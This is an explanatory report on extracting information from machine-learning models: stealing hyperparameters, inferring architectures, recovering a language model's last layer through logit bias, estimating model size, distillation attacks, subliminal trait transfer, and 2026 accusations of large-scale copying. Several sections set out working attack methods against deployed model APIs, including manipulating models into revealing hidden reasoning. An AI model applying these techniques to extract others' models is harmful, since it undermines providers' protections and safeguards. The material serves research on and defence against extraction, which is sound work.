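Many training methods minimise the model's error on the training data plus a penalty for large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit noise. The strength of the penalty, λ, is a hyperparameter. To choose it, a training service usually trains the model many times with different values and tests each version on held-out data. This search often takes more computation than the final training run.

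*Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) showed how to calculate λ from the finished model. The attacker knows the training data and the training method, and either has the weights or first steals them by solving equations. This is a lot for an attacker to know, but a customer who uploaded the data to a training service would know it.

Take ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs and minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose there is one weight, *w*, and two training examples, with inputs 1 and 2 and correct answers 2 and 4. The training method minimises

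(2 − *w*)² + (4 − 2*w*)² + λ*w*² = 5(2 − *w*)² + λ*w*²

Without the penalty, *w* = 2 would fit perfectly. The penalty pulls *w* towards zero, and the attacker can work out how strong it was from how far *w* has moved. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

−10(2 − *w*) + 2λ*w* = 0, which gives λ = 5(2 − *w*)/*w*

If the service returns *w* = 1.6, then λ = 1.25. A model with 500 weights gives 500 such equations for λ, which the attacker solves by least squares.

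The recovered λ is exact if training reached the minimum. If training stopped slightly short, the error in λ is roughly proportional to the remaining distance to the minimum. Wang and Gong tested values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000, and for regression methods the relative error was below 0.0001. Ridge regression was among the easiest cases, because a formula gives its minimum directly.

They also used the attack to save money on Amazon's machine-learning service, with a separate service, SigOpt, searching for λ. Searching for λ and training on half of a 45,210-record banking dataset cost $1.02. Their cheaper method ran the search on 3% of that training data, stole the resulting weights with 200 queries, calculated λ, and then trained once on all the training data with it. This cost $0.16, and the model's accuracy differed from that of the full-price model by 0.92%. Using a 15% sample without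 stealing anything cost $0.15 and gave a difference of 5.1%.

A service can defend itself by rounding the weights it returns. In the example, if the exact weight is 1.64, the true λ is about 1.10. After rounding to 1.6, the attacker gets 1.25, which is 14% too high. But retraining with 1.25 gives a weight of 1.6, only about 2% below the original, so the attacker loses little. In Wang and Gong's simulations, rounding to one decimal place made every estimate of λ worse, but for one classifier the attacker could still come within about 0.1% of the full-price accuracy with a sixth of the computation. An accurate estimate of λ is therefore enough for this attack to work, but not always necessary.

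Rounding protects some methods much less than others. Lasso regression penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, and the attacker's estimate of its λ was still within about 0.1% of the true value after rounding to one decimal place. The ridge formula magnifies rounding errors because it divides by the weights, which are often small, whereas the lasso formula uses only the signs of the weights in that step.

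### Predicting the architecture from answers

No such equation connects a network's answers to its number of layers. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) trained a second network, called a metamodel, to learn the connection from examples. They trained 10,000 digit classifiers with different architectures and training settings, which took 40 days of graphics-processor time. They discarded those with less than 98% accuracy and combined some of the others into ensembles, which gave them 11,282 models in total. They sent the same 100 images to 5,000 of these models and trained the metamodel to predict a model's properties from the 1,000 probabilities it returned.

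The team tested the metamodel on 1,000 models not used to train it. In a stronger version of the attack, they also adjusted the 100 images to make the answers as revealing as possible.

| Property | Guessing | Ordinary images | Adjusted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hidden unit | 25.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% |
| Max pooling (keeping only the largest value in each small patch) | 50.0% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
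| Number of convolutional layers | 33.3% | 67.1% | 80.3% |
| Optimisation algorithm | 33.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| Batch size (examples per training step) | 33.3% | 50.4% | 54.3% |
| Which part of the dataset the model trained on | 14.3% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Average of all 12 properties | 34.9% | 73.4% | 80.1% |

The 80.1% average measures accuracy on individual properties, and the metamodel may get the whole description right much less often. Two of the 12 properties follow from the others. If errors on the remaining ten were independent, all ten would be right only about 13% of the time. This joint figure matters to an attacker who wants to rebuild the victim's exact architecture, but one who only wants to know whether the victim uses max pooling can rely on the accuracy for that property.

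The attack's accuracy also depends on what the service returns. With ordinary images and only the top label, the average fell to 39.5%, barely better than guessing, because accurate digit classifiers nearly always give the same label. With the *least* likely digit instead, the average was 54.4%, but few services would return it. Adjusted images partly solve this problem. Oh and colleagues designed one image that models with max pooling tended to label "1" and models without it "0". That single label detected max pooling 94.8% of the time.

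An attacker can't be sure that the example models resemble the victim. When the metamodel was trained only on networks with two or three layers of each kind and tested on networks with four, it kept about 81% of its advantage over guessing when predicting the other properties. In the hardest of these tests, which used an unfamiliar optimisation algorithm and batch size, it kept 70%. All the example models were also trained on the victim's dataset or parts of it, which *DREAM* (2024) criticises as unrealistic. Its method looks for signs of the architecture that stay the same when the training data changes.

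For larger image classifiers, Oh and colleagues tried to identify only the architecture family, such as ResNet or VGG. They used 19 public ImageNet models from five families. The metamodel identified the right family 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing.

An attacker with access to the machine can often find the architecture in other ways, such as watching the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same machine may share. In a Flush+Reload attack, the attacker clears a function from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to load again. If it loads quickly, the victim used it during the wait. Oliynyk and colleagues describe one such attack that picked out two well-known architectures, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, from 13 candidates, and another attack that inferred a network's depth from its running time. Memory traffic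 and the power and electromagnetic measurements mentioned earlier can also reveal the architecture. How well these attacks work depends strongly on the device. Of these signals, someone who queries the model over the internet can measure only the response time.

### The last layer of a language model

For language models, one architectural fact follows from simple algebra. The last layer turns a list of numbers, the hidden vector, into one logit for each token (word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. The length of the hidden vector is the model's hidden dimension, and it is much smaller than the vocabulary. The smallest of the original Llama models, for example, had a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. The calculation is

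logits = *W* · hidden vector

where the matrix *W* has one row per token and one column per hidden number.

In a model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two, each token has a row of two weights. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying each hidden number by the matching weight in that row and adding the results.

| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt C, hidden vector (−1, 3) |
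|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| fox | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| horse | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| hen | 1, −2 | −3 | 1 | −7 |

The attacker sees only the logits, but each logit for prompt C is twice the logit for A minus the logit for B. The logits for any other prompt will also be a combination of those for A and B. Five unrelated numbers would almost never fit such a pattern. The rank of the table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here it is two, the same as the hidden dimension.

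In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this to measure the hidden dimension of deployed models. The attacker sends more random prompts than the hidden dimension and calculates the rank of the matrix of outputs. Because of rounding errors, no column is an exact combination of the others, so the team looked at the singular values, which measure how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the number of substantial singular values grew with the number of prompts but stopped at 2,048, the true hidden dimension. The result was within one of the true value for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

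The same table gives the attacker a version of the layer. Columns A and B can themselves serve as the weights:

| Token | True weights | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 1, 3 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| fox | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |
| horse | 2, −1 | 0, 5 |
| hen | 1, −2 | −3, 1 |

With the recovered weights, the hidden vector (2, −1) produces exactly the logits of prompt C, just as (−1, 3) does with the true ones. In general, one can multiply *W* by any invertible matrix *G* and the hidden vector by the inverse of *G*, and the two changes cancel:

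(*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*h*) = *Wh*

The logits therefore determine the layer only up to *G*, whose number of entries is the square of the hidden dimension. That is four of the ten numbers in the example, and about 17 million of 131 million for a Llama model with a hidden dimension of 4,096. Carlini and colleagues proved that the structure of a transformer restricts *G* to rotations and reflections, which roughly halves the number of unknowns, but they had an efficient method only for recovering the layer up to a general *G*.

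As with reordered hidden units, the recovered weights have to be aligned with the true ones before comparison. The team found the *G* that brought the two matrices closest together, then measured the remaining error. This alignment doesn't guarantee a close match, because each column of *G* has only 4,096 adjustable numbers to fit 32,000 weights. On the open models, the root-mean-square error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for randomly initialised weights. Carlini and colleagues call this a high-fidelity attack, but it has no fidelity in the sense used here, because a last layer can't answer a prompt without the rest of the model.

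### From log probabilities to logits

Commercial services didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to chosen logits to steer the model towards or away from certain words. An attacker could use the bias to push any token into the top five.

In prompt A, "fox" has the highest logit, 3. If the attacker adds 20 to the logit of "horse", its log probability becomes 17 higher than that of "fox". Subtracting the 20 shows that the original logit of "horse" was 3 lower than that of "fox". Each query reveals such differences for four tokens, and repeated queries cover the whole vocabulary. The attacker gets only differences between logits, but these are enough to find the hidden dimension.

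With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

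OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions. The team recovered the last layers of ada and babbage with an aligned error of at most 0.0007, then deleted the data. It did not recover the last layers of the other three models, to protect their weights. OpenAI asked the team not to publish the dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models. However, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's dimension at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

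Hiding the log probabilities would not have protected the model, because an attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model outputs that token instead. The bias needed gives the difference between the two logits. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the service returned the top five log probabilities. Removing the bias feature stops both attacks, but customers who use the feature lose it. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

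### Estimating size with less access

By 2026, most commercial services returned no more than the log probability of the generated token and did not let users adjust logit bias. In July, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can still estimate the hidden dimension, though much less accurately and at far greater cost.

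In the five-token table, each query now reveals one cell in a random row. To calculate the rank, the attacker needs a block with no gaps, in which every token has appeared at least once for every prompt. A normal prompt makes a few tokens very likely and the rest almost impossible, so Ellis and colleagues used prompts that mixed scripts, emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, which make the model's predictions much more even. They sampled each prompt up to a million times and kept the prompts and tokens that left no gaps.

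In tests on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, the method, called NightVision, estimated the hidden dimension with an average error of 23%. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. Errors were smaller, at 9%, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. At the largest budget, one estimate took about 800 billion tokens, which would cost $800,000 at $1 per million tokens. To get within 30% of the true dimension, NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the attack that used bias.

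NightVision estimates depth from response times. When a prompt is very long, most of the delay before the first token comes from comparing every token in the prompt with every other, once per layer. The delay is then roughly

time = α + β · layers · (prompt length)² · hidden dimension

The attacker measures α and β on open models, times the victim on prompts of different lengths, and solves for the number of layers. The parameter count then follows from the proportions of a typical model. With those of Llama 3 8B,

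parameters ≈ 2 · vocabulary · hidden dimension + 13 · layers · (hidden dimension)²

For 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, this gives 8.0 billion.

If the hidden dimension is estimated 20% too low, the estimated number of layers is 25% too high, and together these errors make the main term of the parameter count 20% too low. Even with the true hidden dimension, estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with at least three billion parameters, and often by more than 100% for smaller models. Estimates would probably be harder to make for a commercial service, because the attacker doesn't know its hardware or how busy it is. Ellis and colleagues didn't test the timing method in varied serving environments.

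### Estimating size from what a model remembers

Other methods need only text. Nikolić's *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (May 2026) relies on the fact that larger models memorise more. The test gives a model fragments of 37 well-known texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and asks for the next word. Nearly every large model was trained on these texts, so differences in accuracy should mostly reflect size.

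Nikolić combined the scores into a single index and fitted a curve relating it to the sizes of 19 open dense models, which use all their weights for every token. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two. Half the predicted size therefore serves as a lower bound. A second bound comes from comparing the target model with the dense models one by one. If the target is significantly more accurate than a dense model with 111 billion parameters, for example, it probably has at least 111 billion. About 90% of these judgements were right in tests on pairs of dense models. The method uses the higher of the two bounds.

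The bounds held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, which makes the results for closed models hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bound of 433 billion parameters, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all had a bound of 111 billion. Models with the same bound can differ greatly in size. Four of the open models with a bound of 111 billion actually had 397, 400, 424 and 1,000 billion parameters, and OpenAI's three models could differ just as much. The identical bounds therefore can't show that OpenAI stopped making its models larger, although Nikolić takes them as a sign that it did.

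*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used obscure facts instead of famous texts. A model can't work out when a minor museum opened, so it has to store the date, which takes parameters. Li asked 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity and fitted a line relating the share of correct answers to the sizes of 93 open models. In a similar leave-one-out test, 72% of the predicted sizes were within a factor of two of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three.

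Better training lets newer models reason well with fewer parameters, which could make comparisons with older models misleading. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no significant trend toward newer models needing fewer parameters to recall obscure facts. A model that refuses to answer will still look smaller than it is, so Li treats the size estimates for heavily safety-tuned models as lower bounds.

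Li's method estimates the number of parameters instead of giving a minimum, but its 90% prediction interval extends about a factor of three in each direction. For an estimate of 300 billion parameters, the interval runs from about 100 to 900 billion. Li acknowledges that this is wider than the margin of the usual approach, which works backwards from a service's prices and speed. But Li's method doesn't depend on guesses about the provider's hardware.

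### What the parts are worth

The clearest financial benefit is Wang and Gong's 84% saving on a training bill, but only someone who already has the training data can get it. Size matters to competitors because it affects what a model costs to run. A ninefold range is too wide for estimating a rival's costs, though it can separate a small model from a very large one. The hidden dimension is more precise, but it doesn't determine size on its own, because models of the same width can have different numbers of layers.

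In the available tests, knowing the architecture helps later attacks only a little. Oh and colleagues used other models to make adversarial examples for ImageNet classifiers. The victim misclassified 82.2% of the altered images when they used models from several families, 85.7% when they used the family that the metamodel had predicted, and 100% when they had full access to the victim. Attackers who train substitutes need the architecture even less, since a different one often works as well or better. Knowing the architecture would be more useful for recovering weights directly, but Shen and colleagues recovered the weights of small networks without knowing it in advance.

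The last layer seems to be worth the least to an attacker. In the 65-billion-parameter Llama model, it contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to extend their attack to the one before it. They considered recovering it important because no one had previously extracted precise information about a deployed transformer.

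Customers may have more use for this information than attackers do. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a model's possible outputs lie in a small region determined by its last layer, and that this region works like a signature. A customer could identify which model produced one complete set of output probabilities, and could use more sets to detect some kinds of unannounced update. The restrictions that providers introduced against extraction also make these checks harder.

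## Observed copying of deployed language models

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused several Chinese AI companies of using very large numbers of replies from American models to train their own. The public evidence they have given consists mostly of records of requests. These records don't measure how closely the resulting models resemble the victim models, and resemblance is harder to define for a model that writes text than for one that picks a label.

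### The goals for a model that writes text

For a language model, task accuracy means capability, the share of tasks the copy gets right. This is easy to measure when a program can check the answer, such as the final number in a maths problem, and much harder for an essay or advice.

Functional equivalence concerns the probabilities that the model gives to possible replies. If *x* is the prompt and *y* is a reply made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the probability of the whole reply is

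*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) · *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) · …

A copy with probabilities *q* is functionally equivalent to a model with probabilities *p* if *q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* and every continuation *y*. Nobody has come close to achieving this with a commercial language model, since the attacks that solve for weights have recovered only the last layer.

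Fidelity can mean two things. One is that the two models write similar replies to the same prompts. The other is that they have similar probabilities, which researchers often measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

average over prompts *x* from *E* of [ sum over replies *y* of *p*(*y* | *x*) · ln( *p*(*y* | *x*) / *q*(*y* | *x*) ) ]

This is zero when the distributions are the same and grows when the copy assigns low probability to replies the victim often gives.

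### Why exact matches are a poor test

Suppose a prompt asks for the result of a coin toss, and the victim answers "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40%. A functionally equivalent copy does the same, so the two give the same answer with probability

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

Suppose a victim model, asked to flip a coin, answers "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% of the time. A copy that always answers "heads" would match the victim 60% of the time, while a perfect copy, sampled independently, would match it only 52% of the time. Counting exact matches would therefore rank the bad copy above the perfect one.

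Exact matches between sampled texts almost disappear as replies get longer. For example, a model might choose between two tokens at each of 100 steps, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Two runs would make the same choice at any one step 82% of the time, but would produce the same complete reply in only about one in 400 million pairs of runs.

A tester can remove the randomness with greedy decoding, which makes both models always pick the most likely token. A functionally equivalent copy then gives exactly the same replies as the original. But greedy replies hide the probabilities, much as hard labels do, so a model that gives "heads" a 51% probability looks the same as one that gives it 99%. A small difference in probabilities can also change one early token, after which the two replies may have little in common.

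An attacker can avoid both problems by collecting fresh replies from the victim and calculating the probability the copy assigns to them. The score is the average of −ln *q*(*y* | *x*), and lower is better. In the coin example, the equivalent copy scores 0.673. A copy that says "heads" 90% of the time scores 0.984, and a copy that always says "heads" scores infinity because it assigns "tails" zero probability. The gap between the first two scores, 0.311, is the KL divergence of the second copy. However, an attacker who sees only text doesn't know that 0.673 is the lowest possible score, so the attacker can rank copies but can't tell how far the best one is from the victim.

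### Capability and similarity in a benchmark

The October 2026 benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compares written replies from a victim model and its copies. The victim, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, used greedy decoding, and the copies started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The benchmark measured similarity on 3,000 open-ended prompts that the attackers hadn't sent before.

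BERTScore, its measure of similarity, pairs each token in one reply with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. Even unrelated English texts get a high raw score, so the benchmark rescales it:

rescaled score = (raw score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the average score for unrelated texts. If it were 0.83, a raw score of 0.89 would be rescaled to 0.35. Identical replies score 1, and very dissimilar ones can score below zero. The measure is sensitive to wording and length but not very sensitive to truth. Two sentences that give different years for the same treaty would score close to 1, while the correct year on its own would score poorly against a full sentence containing it.

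The benchmark varied the number of queries for four of its six attacks. SeqKD trains the copy on the victim's full replies to a fixed list of prompts, and SODA then trains that copy to prefer the victim's replies over its own. Model Leeching keeps only the answers, and QEDKS builds most of its questions from templates and follow-ups to earlier replies. Each cell gives average accuracy on the six tasks, then similarity.

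| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% / 0.343 | 61.10% / 0.337 | 60.54% / 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% / 0.344 | 61.12% / 0.338 | 61.44% / 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% / 0.337 | 61.05% / 0.073 | 56.30% / −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% / 0.350 | 59.10% / 0.349 | 57.69% / 0.350 |

Model Leeching's copy was accurate but unfaithful with 1,000 queries, though not with 100. Between 1,000 and 10,000 queries, SeqKD's accuracy hardly changed while its similarity fell by more than half.

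After only 100 queries (first column), all four copies had nearly the same similarity to the victim, although one of the attacks discards everything except the answer. The most likely explanation is that the smaller Llama already wrote rather like the larger one, since the same company trained both. The benchmark doesn't report a similarity score for the smaller model before training, so it is hard to tell how much any of these attacks increased the similarity. Model Leeching seems to have removed the existing resemblance by teaching the copy to answer briefly.

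SeqKD and SODA lost similarity for another reason. With 10,000 queries, their copies began to repeat themselves, and more than 40% of the four-token sequences in a typical reply were repeats. This barely affected their accuracy, partly because five of the six tasks are multiple-choice and the benchmark scored them by the probability that the copy gave each option. A copy can do well on such a test even if it writes badly. Some of the gap between capability and similarity comes from measuring capability with probabilities and similarity with written text.

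Small differences in the table may not mean much. In another experiment that used SeqKD with the same two models and 1,000 queries, the copy scored 58.29% for accuracy and 0.374 for similarity. The ranking of the attacks also depends on the models. When the attacker copied a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model into a smaller Qwen model not yet trained for conversation, QEDKS was the most accurate of the three attacks tested, at 63.34%, compared with 57.62% for SeqKD.

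### Style without capability

An earlier experiment found the opposite of Model Leeching's result. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly replies from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on targeted tests, the copies closed little or none of the gap between their starting models and ChatGPT, except on tasks heavily covered in the training data. The training had given them ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge.

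A model's style is a consistent pattern, as is a victim model's error of labelling every white cat a rabbit. Every reply shows the style, so a copy needs few replies to learn it. A fact may appear in only one reply, and learning it does little to help the copy answer the next question. A rater who doesn't check the facts will therefore judge the copy to be good because its style matches the victim's.

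The paper found that imitation worked for a narrow task when the attacker collected enough examples of it, and that a stronger starting model helped more than extra imitation data did. These findings are more specific than the widespread interpretation that imitation was not worth pursuing.

Training on a teacher's reasoning has since produced better results. A reply that works through a maths problem step by step shows the student a method it can use on other problems, and a program can discard the examples with wrong answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared largely with its reasoning model R1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American maths competition. The same starting model reached only 47.0% when it was trained without R1's examples, using reinforcement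 learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. DeepSeek owned R1, so this was ordinary distillation, but the student would have learned as much from the same examples if someone else had taken them.

Commercial services now often hide this reasoning. OpenAI's models write long working notes before they answer, but users see only a summary. OpenAI calls the notes "protected reasoning" and warns that they can reveal information the final answer leaves out.

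OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a test of how much difference it makes to train a student model on a teacher's full reasoning instead of summaries. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun) gives the figures in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). OpenAI had a strong teacher model work on programming and defensive security tasks. It then trained two students from the same starting model, one on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other on the full text. Both students then had a little reinforcement learning and were tested on ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro, which measure cybersecurity skills.

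| Test | Stage | Allowance for reasoning | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

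Training on the full reasoning helped when the student models could reason at length, but when their reasoning budget was small, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench. A student that has learned to write long reasoning may reach the limit before it gets to an answer, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

The SEC-bench Pro results also show how hard it is to measure how much copying contributes to a model's performance. The student trained on summaries went from 1.5% to 30.6% during reinforcement learning, after the copying had ended. Reinforcement learning works only if the model already finds some correct answers to reward, and the copied examples may have helped the student do that, so we can't assume that copying contributed only 1.5 points.

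Hiding a model's full reasoning may protect it less than this experiment suggests. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that, after further training with reinforcement learning, a student could improve as much from data that services readily provide as from the complete hidden reasoning. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the students, tasks and training differ. But both experiments measured capability, and neither required the student to reason the way its teacher did.

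### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A copy can also acquire traits that its owner did not intend it to have. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls, then had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and used them to train another copy of the original model. When asked for its favourite animal, this student chose owls over 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Neither people nor other models could find any reference to owls in the numbers.

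The effect depends on shared starting weights, and a model with two weights shows why. Suppose both weights, *a* and *b*, start at 0. The model's liking for owls is *a* + *b*, and its choice of numbers depends on a score, *a* − 2*b*. Training the teacher to like owls moves both weights to 1, so its liking for owls becomes 2 and its number score becomes −1.

The student also starts at 0 and learns only to match the number score of −1. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on that score, so *b* moves twice as far as *a* and in the opposite direction. The student ends at *a* = −0.2 and *b* = 0.4, which gives a number score of −1. These weights also give a liking for owls of 0.2, although the student never trained on that.

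This is no accident of the numbers. Let *g* be the list of changes in the weights that raises the liking for owls fastest, and *h* the same for the number score. Training the teacher moves its weights along *g*, which changes its number score in proportion to *g*·*h*, the products of matching entries added together. The student then moves along *h* by an amount proportional to *g*·*h*, and this changes its liking for owls in proportion to

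(*g*·*h*)²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction or stays where it was. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single small training step from shared starting weights.

The argument fails if the student is a different model. If its number score were 2*a* + *b* instead, it would reach −1 from zero by moving to *a* = −0.4 and *b* = −0.2, and its liking for owls would fall to −0.6. In the experiments, traits generally didn't pass between models that had started from different weights.

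Cloud and colleagues also gave a handwritten-digit classifier extra outputs unrelated to the digits, then trained a student to match only those outputs on images of noise. The student recognised more than half of the test digits if it shared the classifier's starting weights. But in the repeated extractions of the Fashion-MNIST classifier, copies with the victim's starting weights matched it no better on test images than other copies did. The copies learned directly from the labels on pictures of clothing, so sharing starting weights could add much less.

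A copy of a commercial model usually can't pick up traits subliminally, from text that doesn't show them, because the copier doesn't have the original's starting weights. Subliminal transfer could matter when both models are fine-tuned versions of the same public model. A copy can still pick up traits that show in the text itself, such as a habit of apologising or a claim to be the original model.

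### The 2026 reports

Anthropic published the first detailed report of such copying in February 2026. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive ones |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
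| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools over many steps |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, and MiniMax for about four-fifths. Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and in some cases on matching observations by other companies. It says it traced some of the request details to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. It detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

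The traffic that Anthropic describes was concentrated on a few valuable abilities, which is good evidence of what the senders wanted. In a report on Chinese AI, the US think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. Someone who wanted a faithful copy of Claude would sample the whole range of things people ask it, so the narrower traffic fits an attacker who wants capability.

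Some distillers use the victim model to grade answers or produce practice tasks for their own models, rather than to supply replies to imitate. DeepSeek, for example, had Claude grade answers, and the grades could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way learns to write whatever Claude scores highly and doesn't need to see Claude's own replies, so it might become more capable without sounding any more like Claude. OpenAI's revised usage rules, which took effect on 20 November, forbid using its models to grade, rank or select data for building a competing AI. These uses fall outside the usual definition of model extraction, and fidelity is the wrong measure for them.

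The requests for reworded political answers also suggest that the goal was not an exact copy. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers to steer its own models away from censored subjects, and an exact copy of Claude would have hindered that. Anthropic's main safety concern is that copies, it argues, are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This concern also assumes that the copies are unfaithful, because a functionally equivalent copy would refuse the same requests, at least until someone retrained it.

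In July, White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. The Trump administration said that Moonshot had incorporated Fable 5's outputs into its own model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

The widest accusations came in September from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused, and says that the six had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. It names specific models, alleging, for example, that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 and GPT-4o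 data to train Kimi K2.

On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI noticed the first activity on 1 July, saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had counted 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July. The users manipulated the models into revealing text that was meant to stay hidden, without breaking into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, and said it didn't know whether all the activity was connected.

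These figures are far smaller than Anthropic's, and as 日本時事新聞 notes, the 16,000 prompts are attempts, not successes. The two companies also counted different things. Anthropic's total includes ordinary replies collected over whole campaigns, while OpenAI's covers two days of requests for reasoning that the company doesn't normally show.

Both companies claim to have greatly improved their defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a reduction of around 90 to 99% in harvested data. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These percentages measure how much an attacker collects, and a copy's capability need not fall in proportion. In the October benchmark, copies did about as well with 100 replies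 as with 10,000.

### From traffic to a model's performance

The US agencies say that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' development, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic similarly says that the accused labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

Volume can't establish either claim. To find out how much of Kimi K3's performance came from Claude, one would have to train the same model again without Claude's replies and compare the results:

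contribution of copying = capability with the copied data − capability without it

Only Moonshot could run the experiment needed to measure how much Claude's replies contributed to its model. An outsider doesn't know how many of the replies Moonshot kept, what else it trained on or how much reinforcement learning followed. The number of exchanges is also an imprecise measure of the data, since one coding task can take dozens of them. Even if someone measured the contribution, it wouldn't be a fixed share of the model's performance, because without Claude's replies the company might have bought similar data or spent more on reinforcement learning, and lost time instead of capability.

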